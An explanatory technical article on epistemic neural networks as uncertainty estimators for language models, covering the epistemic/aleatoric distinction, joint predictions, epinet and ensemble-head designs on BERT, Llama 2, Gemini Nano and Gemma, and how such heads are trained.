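# Epistemic neural networks as uncertainty estimators for large language models

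## Why a single probability does not show what a model does not know

An epistemic neural network (ENN) takes a random input alongside its ordinary one. Its predictions vary with the random input, and the amount of variation serves as a measure of how much the network has yet to learn. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed the design in 2021. Adding a small ENN to a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, takes far less computation than training several full models. Researchers hope the variation will increase when the model answers outside the range of its training, so that it can serve as a warning.

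*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses drawings to show why a single probability is not enough. A randomly chosen person labels each drawing as either a rabbit or a duck, and a network learns from these labels to predict what the next person will say. Suppose the network gives 50% to each label. If the drawing plainly shows a rabbit, the network has had too little training, and more labelled drawings would help. But 50% may be exactly right for an ambiguous drawing that half the population calls a duck, and then more labels would not improve the prediction. The network's output is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether more training would help.

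*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and could be removed with more data, whereas *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or real ambiguity and would remain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili is at 50/50 on both. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they could not predict the next toss however many past tosses they had seen. Epistemic uncertainty can also be present when the probability is not 50/50. In another of their examples, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% from very little data.

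Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge a weakness in the definitions, which is that whether uncertainty counts as removable depends on what one holds fixed. Two classes of object may overlap when a learner measures one property but separate cleanly once it measures a second, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric disappears. The usual convention is to keep the form of the inputs fixed and let "more data" mean more examples of the same kind. This matters for language because a question may be ambiguous as typed but clear once the user adds a sentence.

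### Two labels instead of one

The rabbit-or-duck network gives a *marginal prediction*: probabilities for the label of a single input. A *joint prediction* gives probabilities for combinations of labels across several inputs, and this is where the two kinds of uncertainty come apart. Show the same ambiguous drawing to two people and ask for the probability of each pair of answers. If the uncertainty is purely epistemic, everyone would agree about the drawing and the network merely lacks the knowledge of which way:

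| Purely epistemic | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First person: rabbit | 1/2 | 0 |
| First person: duck | 0 | 1/2 |

If it is purely aleatoric, one person's answer carries no information about the next person's:

| Purely aleatoric | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First person: rabbit | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First person: duck | 1/4 | 1/4 |

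Every row and every column adds up to 1/2 in both tables, so the marginal predictions are the same and cannot distinguish the two cases. Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose that either 90% of people see a rabbit or only 10% do, and that both possibilities are equally likely. The marginal prediction is still 50/50, but each of the two matching pairs has probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and each of the mismatched pairs has probability 0.09.

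Knowing whether uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge can lead to better decisions. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes two coins, one fair and one that is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or a coin that always lands tails. A player who wants as many heads as possible should start with the second coin, keep it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair one if it lands tails. Over ten tosses this plan yields 7.25 heads on average (half the time ten, half the time 4.5), against five for a player who stays with the fair coin. Marginal predictions, which treat each toss separately, give both coins a 50% chance of heads, so they provide no reason to prefer the plan.

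The problem can also arise without repeated trials. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a service recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. One film is almost certain to please the first type and bore the second, and another does the reverse. The other two films are safer choices, each pleasing one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5. Each safer film therefore has a 0.62 probability of pleasing the user, compared with 0.5 for each divisive film, so ranking the films individually selects the two safer ones. But a user who gets those two has a more than 10% chance of liking neither, whereas a user who gets the two divisive films will almost certainly like one. If the service knew the user's type, the reactions to different films would be independent. They are correlated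 only because the service does not know the type, and only a joint prediction includes that correlation.

### What a language model outputs

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". To write text, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

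The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers of computation. The vectors from the final layer before the output make up the *last hidden layer*. The vector at the latest position roughly summarizes the text so far. One more step turns that vector into *logits*, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

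Like the rabbit-or-duck network's probabilities, these do not show why the model is uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two situations. In one, the next token is the result of a die roll, and a good model should spread its probability over six numbers. In the other, the earlier text determines the next token, but the model has not had enough training to learn the connection. It may spread its probability in this case too.

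During *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Jurafsky and Martin cite a version of Llama 3.1 that has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as instructions with suitable responses or sentences with labels.

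A *reward model* is a language model that developers have adapted to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small linear layer to the last hidden layer and outputs a single number for a prompt and its response. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Because human ratings are slow, costly and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, developers use the reward model in place of human raters while they train a chatbot. Here too, a single number is ambiguous, because a middling score may mean that the response is middling or that no human rater ever compared that sort of response with anything.

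### Disagreement among copies

The most direct remedy is an *ensemble*, which involves training several networks on the same data from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, because each extrapolates in its own way. If ten networks all give a drawing a 50/50 chance of being a rabbit or a duck, they express aleatoric uncertainty. If five are certain it is a rabbit and five are certain it is a duck, they express epistemic uncertainty. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so only the disagreement between networks distinguishes them.

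Every member of an ensemble is a complete network, so the compute needed to train and run the ensemble grows in proportion to its size. Ten copies of the Llama model above would hold more than four trillion parameters, and developers would have to train each copy on 15 trillion tokens. Ten may also be too few, since Osband and colleagues compare their own method with large ensembles that have hundreds of members. Other methods use less compute by running a single model repeatedly. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that these methods often mix the two kinds of uncertainty when a model generates text token by token, and that they still need several passes through the large network.

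A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over parameter settings, whereas an ordinary network ends training with a single setting. It begins with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before any data, and shifts weight towards the settings that explain the data well. Any setting drawn from the resulting distribution is a full working network, and the variation between draws is the epistemic uncertainty. In principle this method captures epistemic uncertainty completely, but the exact calculation is intractable even for small systems, so researchers use approximations. An ensemble can serve as a rough one.

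### Adding an index

Where an ordinary network computes f(x) from an input x, an ENN computes f(x, z). The extra argument z is the *epistemic index*, a number, vector or label that comes at random from a fixed distribution. Common choices for this distribution are an even draw from a finite list and a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each value of z selects one of the network's plausible predictions. To get a joint prediction for n inputs, one holds z fixed across all of them, multiplies the probabilities and only then averages over z:

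P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of [ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z) ]

The joint prediction multiplies the label probabilities at each z, then averages the products over z. A network that gives 50/50 at every z therefore assigns 1/4 to each pair of labels, which is the aleatoric table. If instead half the values of z give rabbit probability 1 and the other half give duck probability 1, the matching pairs get 1/2 each and the mismatched pairs get 0, which is the epistemic table. Averaging before multiplying would treat the labels as independent, so the ambiguous drawing would produce the aleatoric table in both cases.

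An ordinary ensemble fits the definition if its members are numbered 1 to K, z is drawn uniformly from those numbers, and f(x, z) is the output of member z. A Bayesian neural network fits if some function turns the random z into a draw of the parameters. A conventional network also fits, as an ENN that ignores its index. The ENN is therefore better thought of as a common interface than as a particular method, which is how Osband and colleagues present it. They do not treat the parameters as unknown quantities to infer, and they judge a network only by the quality of its predictions, including joint predictions.

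Because the parameters need not represent a distribution over whole networks, most of a model can stay the same for every value of the index z while a small part varies. Osband and colleagues' own design, the *epinet*, is a small network that depends on z and adds its output to that of an existing model.

The definition of an ENN does not ensure that variation across z reflects gaps in the network's knowledge. A badly built ENN's outputs could vary widely on inputs that are common in its training data and hardly at all on inputs unlike anything in that data. Whether the variation reflects those gaps depends on how designers build and train the network, and experiments are needed to check it.

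The idea came from DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team, whose members included Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy. The team studied agents that learn by acting. Like the coin player, these agents need to know at every step which of their uncertainties are worth running an experiment to resolve. The team first posted *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues) in 2021, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2023.

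### Wrong answers, ambiguous questions and unfamiliar inputs

People often want to use a language model's uncertainty estimate to catch mistakes, but a model can give a wrong answer a high probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% probability and the other as a stone wall with 88%. An ENN can fail in the same way. If its training data repeat a popular misconception often enough, every value of z will yield the same false answer, and the spread across those values will be close to zero.

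A model can also be uncertain because a question is ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone asking "Can you hand me the box?" in a room with two boxes, where the sensible reply is to ask which one. A model that divides its probability evenly between the boxes has made no error, and further training on similar requests would not reveal which box this speaker wants. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so an ideal ENN would give the same even division at every value of z.

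Predictions should vary with z when an input is unlike the training data, though the model may still answer correctly, by luck or because what it learned elsewhere carries over. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), the standard account misleadingly implies that epistemic uncertainty rises automatically as inputs move away from the training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have had to cover too many different quantities, and that a model's uncertainty is separate from both its accuracy and the noise in the data. In their view, uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model, and some check against outside evidence is essential. An ENN on top of a language model therefore needs to be checked on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, at a minimum, because success at spotting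 wrong answers to familiar questions does not show how the spread of its predictions behaves on unfamiliar ones.

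## How the uncertainty head is built and joined to a language model

An uncertainty head is a small network that adjusts the output of a pretrained model, called the *base network*. It takes in a random index and *features*, which are numbers from inside the base network. Designers have built such heads for language models in two ways. An *epinet* is one network that takes an index vector as part of its input. An *ensemble of heads* is a set of separate small networks, and the index picks one of them.

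### One input through an epinet

Osband and colleagues attached an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters that developers often fine-tune to classify text. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT processes the two sentences together in a single pass. The 768 numbers in its last hidden layer are the features, and an output layer turns them into three logits, one for each label.

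Next, the system draws an index z, a vector of ten independent standard Gaussian numbers. The epinet takes the features and z and returns three numbers. The system adds these to BERT's logits and applies the softmax to the sums. Drawing a new z changes the epinet's output and therefore the probabilities.

Suppose BERT's logits are 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If one draw of z adds 1, −0.9 and 0 to the logits, the first label rises to 91%. If another draw adds −1, 0.9 and 0, the first label falls to 26% and the second leads with 64%. Such large disagreement between draws would suggest epistemic uncertainty.

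### The equation and the stop-gradient

Osband and colleagues write the combined network as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(sg[φ(x)], z)

Here μ(x) is the base network's logits, φ(x) is the features and σ is the epinet. The epinet only has to supply corrections to the first term, rather than solve the whole task from the features alone.

The letters sg stand for *stop-gradient*. Training calculates gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The stop-gradient treats the features as fixed numbers in that calculation, so training cannot reshape them to suit the epinet. Training can still change the epinet's own parameters, and also the base network through μ(x), as happens when BERT is fine-tuned.

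Without the stop-gradient, errors from the randomly initialized head would flow back into BERT and disturb the features its ordinary predictions rely on. Osband and colleagues report that training with the stop-gradient more reliably produced models that did well on new data. They observed this during development and did not test it in either of their two sets of ablation experiments, which vary one setting at a time. When the base network is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed, the stop-gradient makes no difference.

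### Learnable and prior networks

The epinet is itself the sum of two networks:

σ(φ, z) = σᴸ(φ, z) + σᴾ(φ, z)

The *prior network* σᴾ has random parameters that never change. The *learnable network* σᴸ starts with outputs close to zero, and training adjusts it. Before training, the variation across z therefore comes from the prior network, which gives each z its own arbitrary set of corrections. Training fits the sum of the two networks to the labels for many values of z. Where there is data, the learnable network has to offset the prior network's corrections. Elsewhere, training doesn't require this, so the differences between values of z should remain.

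Without the prior network, every z would start from almost the same predictions and then train on the same labels, so little would make them diverge. The spread could be small even for inputs far from any data. Without the learnable network, the prior network's random variation would stay the same however much data the system had.

The scale of the prior network's output also affects performance. In tests on small synthetic problems, Osband and colleagues found that joint predictions got worse if the scale was too low or too high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, performance fell quickly once the scale became too large. For BERT they used a scale of 1, and the results were not very sensitive to the choice of scale.

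The learnable network has the form

σᴸ(φ, z) = mlp([φ, z])ᵀ z

The brackets mean that the features and the index are joined end to end into one vector. The mlp is a *multilayer perceptron*, a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants. Between layers, the BERT version replaces negative numbers with zero. With a ten-number index and three labels, the mlp outputs 30 numbers, arranged as a table of ten rows and three columns. Multiplying the transposed table by z scales each of the ten rows by the matching number in z and adds up the rows, which leaves one number per label.

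An index z of only two numbers could produce the additions in the example above. Suppose the table's two rows are (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) and (−0.8, 1, 0.4), and z is (1, −0.5). The first row times 1 plus the second row times −0.5 equals (1, −0.9, 0). If the table stayed the same, reversing both signs in z would give (−1, 0.9, 0). In a real epinet, the table would change somewhat, because z is also an input to the mlp.

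The index z therefore enters twice, at the MLP's input and at its output. If it entered only at the input, its ten numbers would be a small part of the 778 there, and the MLP could learn to give them almost no weight. Using z only at the output would make the corrections proportional to z, so each logit would follow a bell curve centred on the base network's value. Using it in both places also allows other distributions, such as two separate clusters of predictions.

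In the BERT version, the prior network has the same form as the learnable one but has its own fixed random weights. For the synthetic problems, Osband and colleagues instead built the prior from eight tiny networks, one for each number in the index z, and weighted their outputs by z.

### Why many draws need only one pass

The logits μ(x) and features φ(x) do not depend on z, so the system can run the base network once, store both, and repeat only the head's calculation for each new draw of z.

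The saving in computation is large. In the BERT example, the learnable and prior networks have about 86,000 parameters between them, so a thousand draws take roughly 86 million multiplications. BERT has about 85 million parameters outside its table of token vectors and uses nearly all of them for every token, so a thousand draws take about as much computation as one extra token of text. A conventional ensemble of a thousand BERT models would have to process the whole text a thousand times. In the ImageNet experiments, the base networks were smaller and the epinets larger, but a thousand draws still took less than half of the total computation. Modern chips can often run the draws in parallel, so they may add no time.

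This only works while the input stays the same. If a chatbot wrote a separate answer for each z, then once the answers differed by a token, the base network would have to process each one separately.

It also depends on keeping z out of the base network. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the variation between ensemble members inside the base network. All members share one frozen transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and each adds its own small matrices to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On one image task, 16 members needed about one-fourteenth as many parameters as 16 full models. But the members' internal activations differ, so each member still needs its own pass through the network. In return, the members can differ in the features themselves, which a head attached at the end cannot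 change.

### How large the head is

For BERT, with 768 features, a ten-number index, two hidden layers of 50 units and three labels, the learnable network contains:

- (768 + 10) × 50 weights and 50 constants in the first hidden layer, or 38,950 parameters
- 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants in the second, or 2,550
- 50 × 30 weights and 30 constants in the output layer, or 1,530

The total is 43,030 trained parameters, about 0.04% of BERT's roughly 110 million. The prior network adds the same number of parameters, which need storage but no training.

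The output layer is the smallest of the three here because there are only three labels. It needs one output for each pair of label and index number, so it grows in proportion to both. A language model that predicts the next token has a label for every token in its vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and the same hidden layers, the output layer alone would have 16.3 million parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the whole learnable network for BERT. Hidden layers of 50 units are also narrow for such a task, and with 1,024 units the output layer would have 328 million parameters.

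Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, faced this problem when they attached an epinet to Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They reused Llama's vocabulary layer. The epinet outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as Llama's hidden vectors, and the vocabulary layer converts it into 32,000 logits. In effect, the epinet shifts the hidden vector instead of correcting each token's score separately.

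In Verma and colleagues' final version, the index has three numbers and each hidden layer has 1,024 units. The output layer has 12.6 million parameters, whereas one that mapped directly to the vocabulary would have needed about 98 million. They report that the whole trained head has about 22 million parameters, which agrees with the layer widths. They also say this is around 0.1% of Llama's parameters, but 22 million is about 0.3% of seven billion.

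Their design differs from the BERT version in two other ways. The epinet takes features from both the last layer and an earlier one that can change from token to token. It also adds its output to logits from DoLa instead of Llama's ordinary logits. DoLa contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of the earlier layer and is meant to make answers more factual.

An index of three numbers may be too short. Verma and colleagues kept the index short because longer ones made the network more complex and slowed its training. In ablations by Osband and colleagues, however, a longer index improved joint predictions on both synthetic problems and ImageNet. Fast training shows that a head can fit its data, but its output may still vary too little across z.

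### Ensembles of heads

A reward model outputs a single score, so a large vocabulary is not a problem and even a separate network for every index value can be practical. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with ten such networks on Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google. They kept Nano frozen and fed its last hidden layer to each network, which has two hidden layers of 128 units and outputs a score for a response. The index, a whole number from 1 to 10 drawn with equal probability, selects the network that supplies the score.

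This version has no separate prior networks. Each of the ten networks starts from different random weights, and training penalises large changes from those weights, so some of the initial randomness remains. The networks are small. If Nano's hidden vectors held 2,000 numbers (an illustrative width), the ten networks would have about 2.7 million parameters in total. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried other ensemble sizes and found that the benefit levelled off at around ten.

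Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a much larger ensemble on a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their reward model has 100 fixed prior networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, and 100 trained "differential" networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The differential networks correspond to the learnable network in an epinet. The index runs from 0 to 100. At 0, the model uses a separate head that gives its ordinary best estimate. At any other value, it adds the outputs of the prior and differential networks with that number.

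In this system, training updates Gemma only through the best-estimate head. The 100 differential networks then train on Gemma's features without changing them. The stop-gradient in the BERT version likewise lets the base network learn the task while preventing the uncertainty networks from altering it.

Asghari and colleagues put the increase in parameters at "well under 5%", but their layer widths imply more. The last hidden layer of the 9B Gemma model has 3,584 numbers. With an input of that size, each prior network has about 0.98 million parameters and each differential network about 4.7 million. All 200 networks have roughly 570 million parameters, or 6.3% of nine billion, and the trained differential networks alone account for 5.2%. The total would be below 5% only if the input had fewer than about 2,640 numbers. The increase is still tiny compared with using 100 copies of Gemma, which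 would have 900 billion parameters.

An epinet needs far fewer parameters than an ensemble of separate heads to produce the same number of predictions for an input. On BERT, a separate head with two hidden layers of 50 units and three outputs would have about 41,000 parameters, so 100 of them would have 4.1 million. The epinet has 43,000 trained parameters and can produce any number of predictions. But these all come from the same weights, so they can differ less freely than those of an ensemble, whose heads share only the features.

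### Which systems use which design

The heads on BERT and Llama 2 are epinets. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč, 2025) also attaches epinets to four BERT-type models, one each for Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. The reward models on Gemini Nano and Gemma both use ensembles of heads.

| System | Design | Base network | Features from | Index | Size of head | Base frozen? |
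|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Epinet | BERT, about 110 million parameters | Last hidden layer | 10 Gaussian numbers | Two hidden layers of 50; about 43,000 trained parameters | No |
| Verma and colleagues | Epinet | Llama 2 7B | Last layer and an earlier one | 3 numbers | Two hidden layers of 1,024; about 22 million trained parameters | Yes |
| Kubík and colleagues | Epinet | Four BERT-type models | Last hidden layer | Gaussian numbers, how many not stated | One hidden layer, width not stated | No |
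| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ensemble of heads | Gemini Nano | Last hidden layer | Whole number, 1 to 10 | 10 networks with two hidden layers of 128 | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble of heads | Gemma 9B | Last hidden layer | Whole number, 0 to 100 | 100 prior and 100 trained networks; about 570 million parameters | No, but only the best-estimate head changes it |

The papers on all five systems use the term "epistemic neural network", so readers can easily credit the epinet with results that came from an ensemble of heads. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their own ensemble "particularly simple" and cite the work on epinets as evidence that other designs better balance computation and quality. But they did not try an epinet on Gemini Nano, so their experiments cannot show whether it would have done better or worse than the ensemble.

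In all five systems, the head receives information about the text only through the base network's features. If an unfamiliar text and a familiar one produce the same features, the head will give both the same spread. The ImageNet version could give two images different corrections even if their features were identical, because part of its prior network was a set of small random networks that took the image itself as input.

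## What the head is trained on

Developers usually train an uncertainty head on the same labelled examples as an ordinary classifier, and with the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. For BERT, each example is a pair of sentences with the correct one of three labels. No example is labelled "uncertain", and developers do not add unfamiliar inputs, so any spread in the head's predictions on such inputs has to come from the head's design and from what training leaves unchanged.

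### One training step

Osband and colleagues trained BERT and its epinet together by repeating four operations:

1. Take a small batch of labelled examples. They used four, which the system picked from 40 random candidates.
2. Draw several values of the index z. They drew ten.
3. For every pairing of an example with a z, compute the *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.
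4. Add up the 40 results and adjust the trainable parameters slightly to reduce the total.

In the earlier BERT example, one draw of z gave the first label 91% and another gave it 26%. If the first label is correct, the losses are 0.10 and 1.34. The gradient on that label's logit is almost eight times as large for the second draw, so training mostly changes the predictions at values of z where the predicted label was wrong.

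This loss is computed separately for each z and does not involve joint predictions. For the same average probability, it is lower when the draws agree. The two losses above average 0.72, but if both draws had given the label 58%, the average of their probabilities, the loss would have been 0.54. Training on this loss alone would therefore tend to remove the spread between draws.

The number of draws per step seems to matter little. Osband and colleagues used five on ImageNet, and changing the number did not noticeably affect the results.

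### How the spread survives

The prior network keeps the predictions for different index values different wherever the training examples do not make them agree. For example, suppose a head predicts a single number from two features, and its index has only two values, A and B. The prior network outputs a weighted sum of the features, with weights (2, 1) for A and (−1, −2) for B. The learnable network has its own pair of weights for each index value, all starting at zero.

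The only training point has features (1, 0), and the correct output is 1. Before training, the head outputs 2 for A and −1 for B. Training moves the first learnable weight to −1 for A and to 2 for B, so both outputs become 1. The second learnable weights stay at zero because the training point's second feature is zero, so changing them would not affect the loss.

| Features | A before | B before | A after | B after |
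|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training point | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | −3 | 3 | 3 |

At (0, 1), the whole gap between A and B remains. At (3, 0) it has disappeared, even though that input is also some distance from the training point, because the head extends what it learned along the first feature. Disagreement therefore survives in directions the training examples don't cover, but not necessarily at every input far from them. Real heads are not linear, so it is harder to predict how much a correction at one input will affect others. In an epinet, a correction at one z also affects the output at other values of z, because they share weights.

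With class labels, the learnable network does not have to cancel the prior network exactly. For example, if the correct one of two labels leads by 5 logits at one z and by 8 at another, its probabilities are 99.3% and 99.97%, which are practically the same.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced the fixed prior network for agents that learn by trial and error. It addressed the case where an agent has not yet found any reward. The members of an ordinary ensemble, trained only on zeros, may then all learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. Adding a different random function to each member makes such agreement unlikely in places the agent has never visited. Classifiers in an ensemble could agree in the same way if nearly all their training examples had one label.

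### Class labels, preferences and next tokens

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives the general form of the training objective:

total loss = average over z of [ sum over examples of loss(example, z) ] + penalty on the parameters

Only the loss inside the brackets depends on the kind of data. For class labels, it is the cross-entropy described above:

loss = −ln p(correct label | x, z)

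For human preferences, the reward model scores the two responses with the same z, and the *Bradley-Terry model* turns the scores into a probability of choosing the first:

P(first chosen | z) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

r₁ and r₂ are the two scores at that z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response the person chose. With scores of 2 and 1, the first response has a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose it and 1.31 if the person chose the other.

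Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. One head could therefore score every response ten points higher than another head does, and the two would still agree on every comparison. The choices do not determine the overall level of the scores, so some of the spread in raw scores may be unrelated to which response is better.

Preference labels are also noisy. In the Gemini Nano experiments, where a larger model simulated the human choices, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that two queries about the same pair of responses produced the same choice only about 62% of the time. This is roughly the rate of agreement expected for a pair in which one response is chosen three times out of four.

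In next-token prediction, the label is the token that comes next in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. After "So long and thanks for", a model that gives "all" 44% and "that" 8% has a loss of 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Much of this loss is aleatoric, since many passages could reasonably continue in several ways. Verma and colleagues used this loss to train the head they added to Llama 2. They wrote that nobody had previously trained an epistemic neural network on next-token prediction alone, and they hypothesized that it would work.

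### Penalties on the weights

The penalty in the training objective is a form of *regularisation*, which discourages parameters from moving further than fitting the data requires. For epinets, Osband and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared parameters, which pushes the parameters towards zero. A learnable network with small weights adds little to the head's output, so the output stays close to that of the prior network unless the training examples move it away.

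The reward model on Gemini Nano instead uses a penalty that pulls its heads towards their random initial weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the strength of this penalty inversely proportional to the number of choices collected, so after 3,200 choices it was one-hundredth of what it had been after the first batch of 32. The initial weights therefore have the most influence early on, and the data gradually outweigh them.

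For linear models, pulling the weights towards their random initial values is equivalent to adding a fixed random prior function, but in deeper networks the two can behave very differently. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer compared them on a game in which an agent moves down a grid and earns a reward only if it goes right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. Ensembles of 20 small networks learned to solve large grids with added prior functions but not with the pull towards initial weights, and strengthening the pull brought little or no benefit.

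Osband and colleagues suggest that this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, so a constraint on the weights controls the outputs only loosely. The result is a reason to prefer prior networks, but it comes from small networks learning a game, and nobody has reported the same comparison for heads on a language model. Asghari and colleagues used prior networks in their later reward model, but they changed many other things at the same time.

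### Dropping examples for some index values

Prior networks do not account for chance in the labels. Suppose ten people label an ambiguous drawing and seven of them see a rabbit. If every head trains on all ten labels, every head may settle on 70%, even though ten labels are too few to establish that figure. If each head instead trains on a random five, the share of rabbit labels in its training set can range from 40% to 100%. With a thousand labels, nearly all the random halves would be within a few points of 70%. The spread between heads therefore reflects how much the estimate depends on which people happened to answer.

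This technique is a version of the *bootstrap*, a standard method in statistics. In an ensemble, each member ignores a random selection of the examples throughout training. An epinet has infinitely many index values, so Osband and colleagues describe a rule that gives each example i a fixed random vector cᵢ of length 1. The example counts at index z only if

cᵢ · z > Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the fraction of index values that should ignore the example, and Φ⁻¹ converts that fraction into a threshold on the bell curve. If p is one-half, the threshold is zero. Each example then counts for half of all index values, and always for the same half.

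In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested when adding the bootstrap to prior functions helps. They trained ensembles on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the original labels, which contain little noise, adding the bootstrap to prior functions of a well-chosen scale did not improve joint predictions. Dropping half the examples made even the marginal predictions worse. The researchers suspected this was because the labels were clean and the ensembles had only ten members.

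They then replaced the labels of 25% of the images in five of the classes with labels from the other five. Prior functions alone gave almost no improvement over a plain ensemble. Bootstrapping, by dropping 10% or 25% of the examples for each ensemble member, clearly improved joint predictions, and dropping 10% also improved marginal ones. Bootstrapping also improved joint predictions on synthetic two-class problems with 25% of the labels flipped in one class. The benefit was greatest with a moderate amount of data. Prior functions mattered most when there were very few examples, and little uncertainty remained when there were very many.

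In both experiments, some inputs had much noisier labels than others, and Dwaracherla and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap is useful because of this variation. If the noise is the same everywhere, a suitable scale for the prior functions can compensate for the lack of a bootstrap. The noise in human preference labels probably does vary, since people agree about some pairs of responses and are divided over others. But the training losses for the reward models on Gemini Nano and Gemma include no bootstrap, nor do the losses for the epinets on BERT and ImageNet.

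### Frozen and tuned base networks

Freezing the base network reduces the compute needed to train the head. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues trained the base networks for 90 passes through the photographs, froze them and then trained the epinets for nine. A frozen network always produces the same features for the same input, so developers can compute the features once and store them. However, the head then has to work with features that may not suit the task. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept Gemini Nano frozen, but they expected that tuning it too would improve performance and left that for future work.

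BERT learns at the same time as its epinet. Its logits are part of the sum at every z, so each training step combines the corrections from all ten draws. BERT can learn the corrections common to all index values, which leaves the epinet to learn the differences between them. But BERT's features change as it learns, so the epinet has to keep adjusting to them. The prior network's outputs also change, even though its weights are fixed, because it takes these features as input.

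Training a base network this way also exposes it to noise from the random draws of z. This noise appears not to have harmed BERT. When Osband and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen examples from a large sentence-pair dataset, test accuracy was essentially the same with and without an epinet.

In the 2026 reward model, Asghari and colleagues kept this noise out of Gemma by training Gemma only through the best-estimate head. After each batch of 64 choices, they made that update first and then trained each differential network separately, using the same preference loss throughout.

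Gemma's update rule is therefore the same as it would be without the uncertainty networks. The networks still influence what Gemma learns, because the system uses their disagreement to choose which pairs of responses to ask about. The features also keep changing from batch to batch, so the differential networks have to adjust to them, as BERT's epinet does. None of these studies compared the three arrangements on the same model, so it is unclear which gives the most reliable spread.

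### Too little data, too much training and a badly scaled prior

With very little data, the head's spread comes almost entirely from the prior network. A large spread is appropriate at that stage, but differences in spread between inputs are mostly arbitrary. Leaving out the prior does not help. In synthetic tests by Dwaracherla and colleagues, ensembles without prior functions did little better than a uniform guess on small training sets.

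Too much training can make the spread too small, because heads that memorise noisy labels may all become confident of the same accidental answers. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 updates after each batch of preferences. Most of their methods overfitted and performed worse beyond a certain number of updates, but the one that selects the pairs on which the heads disagree most benefited from more updates. Overfitting was also a problem for the head on Llama 2.

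If the scale of the prior network is too small, there is little disagreement to preserve. If it is too large, training may fail to cancel the prior network even on familiar inputs, and the head will then overstate its uncertainty on them. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the exact value made little difference within the right range, but that range depends on the problem. They used a scale of 30 in one CIFAR10 experiment and searched values from 0 to 10 in another.

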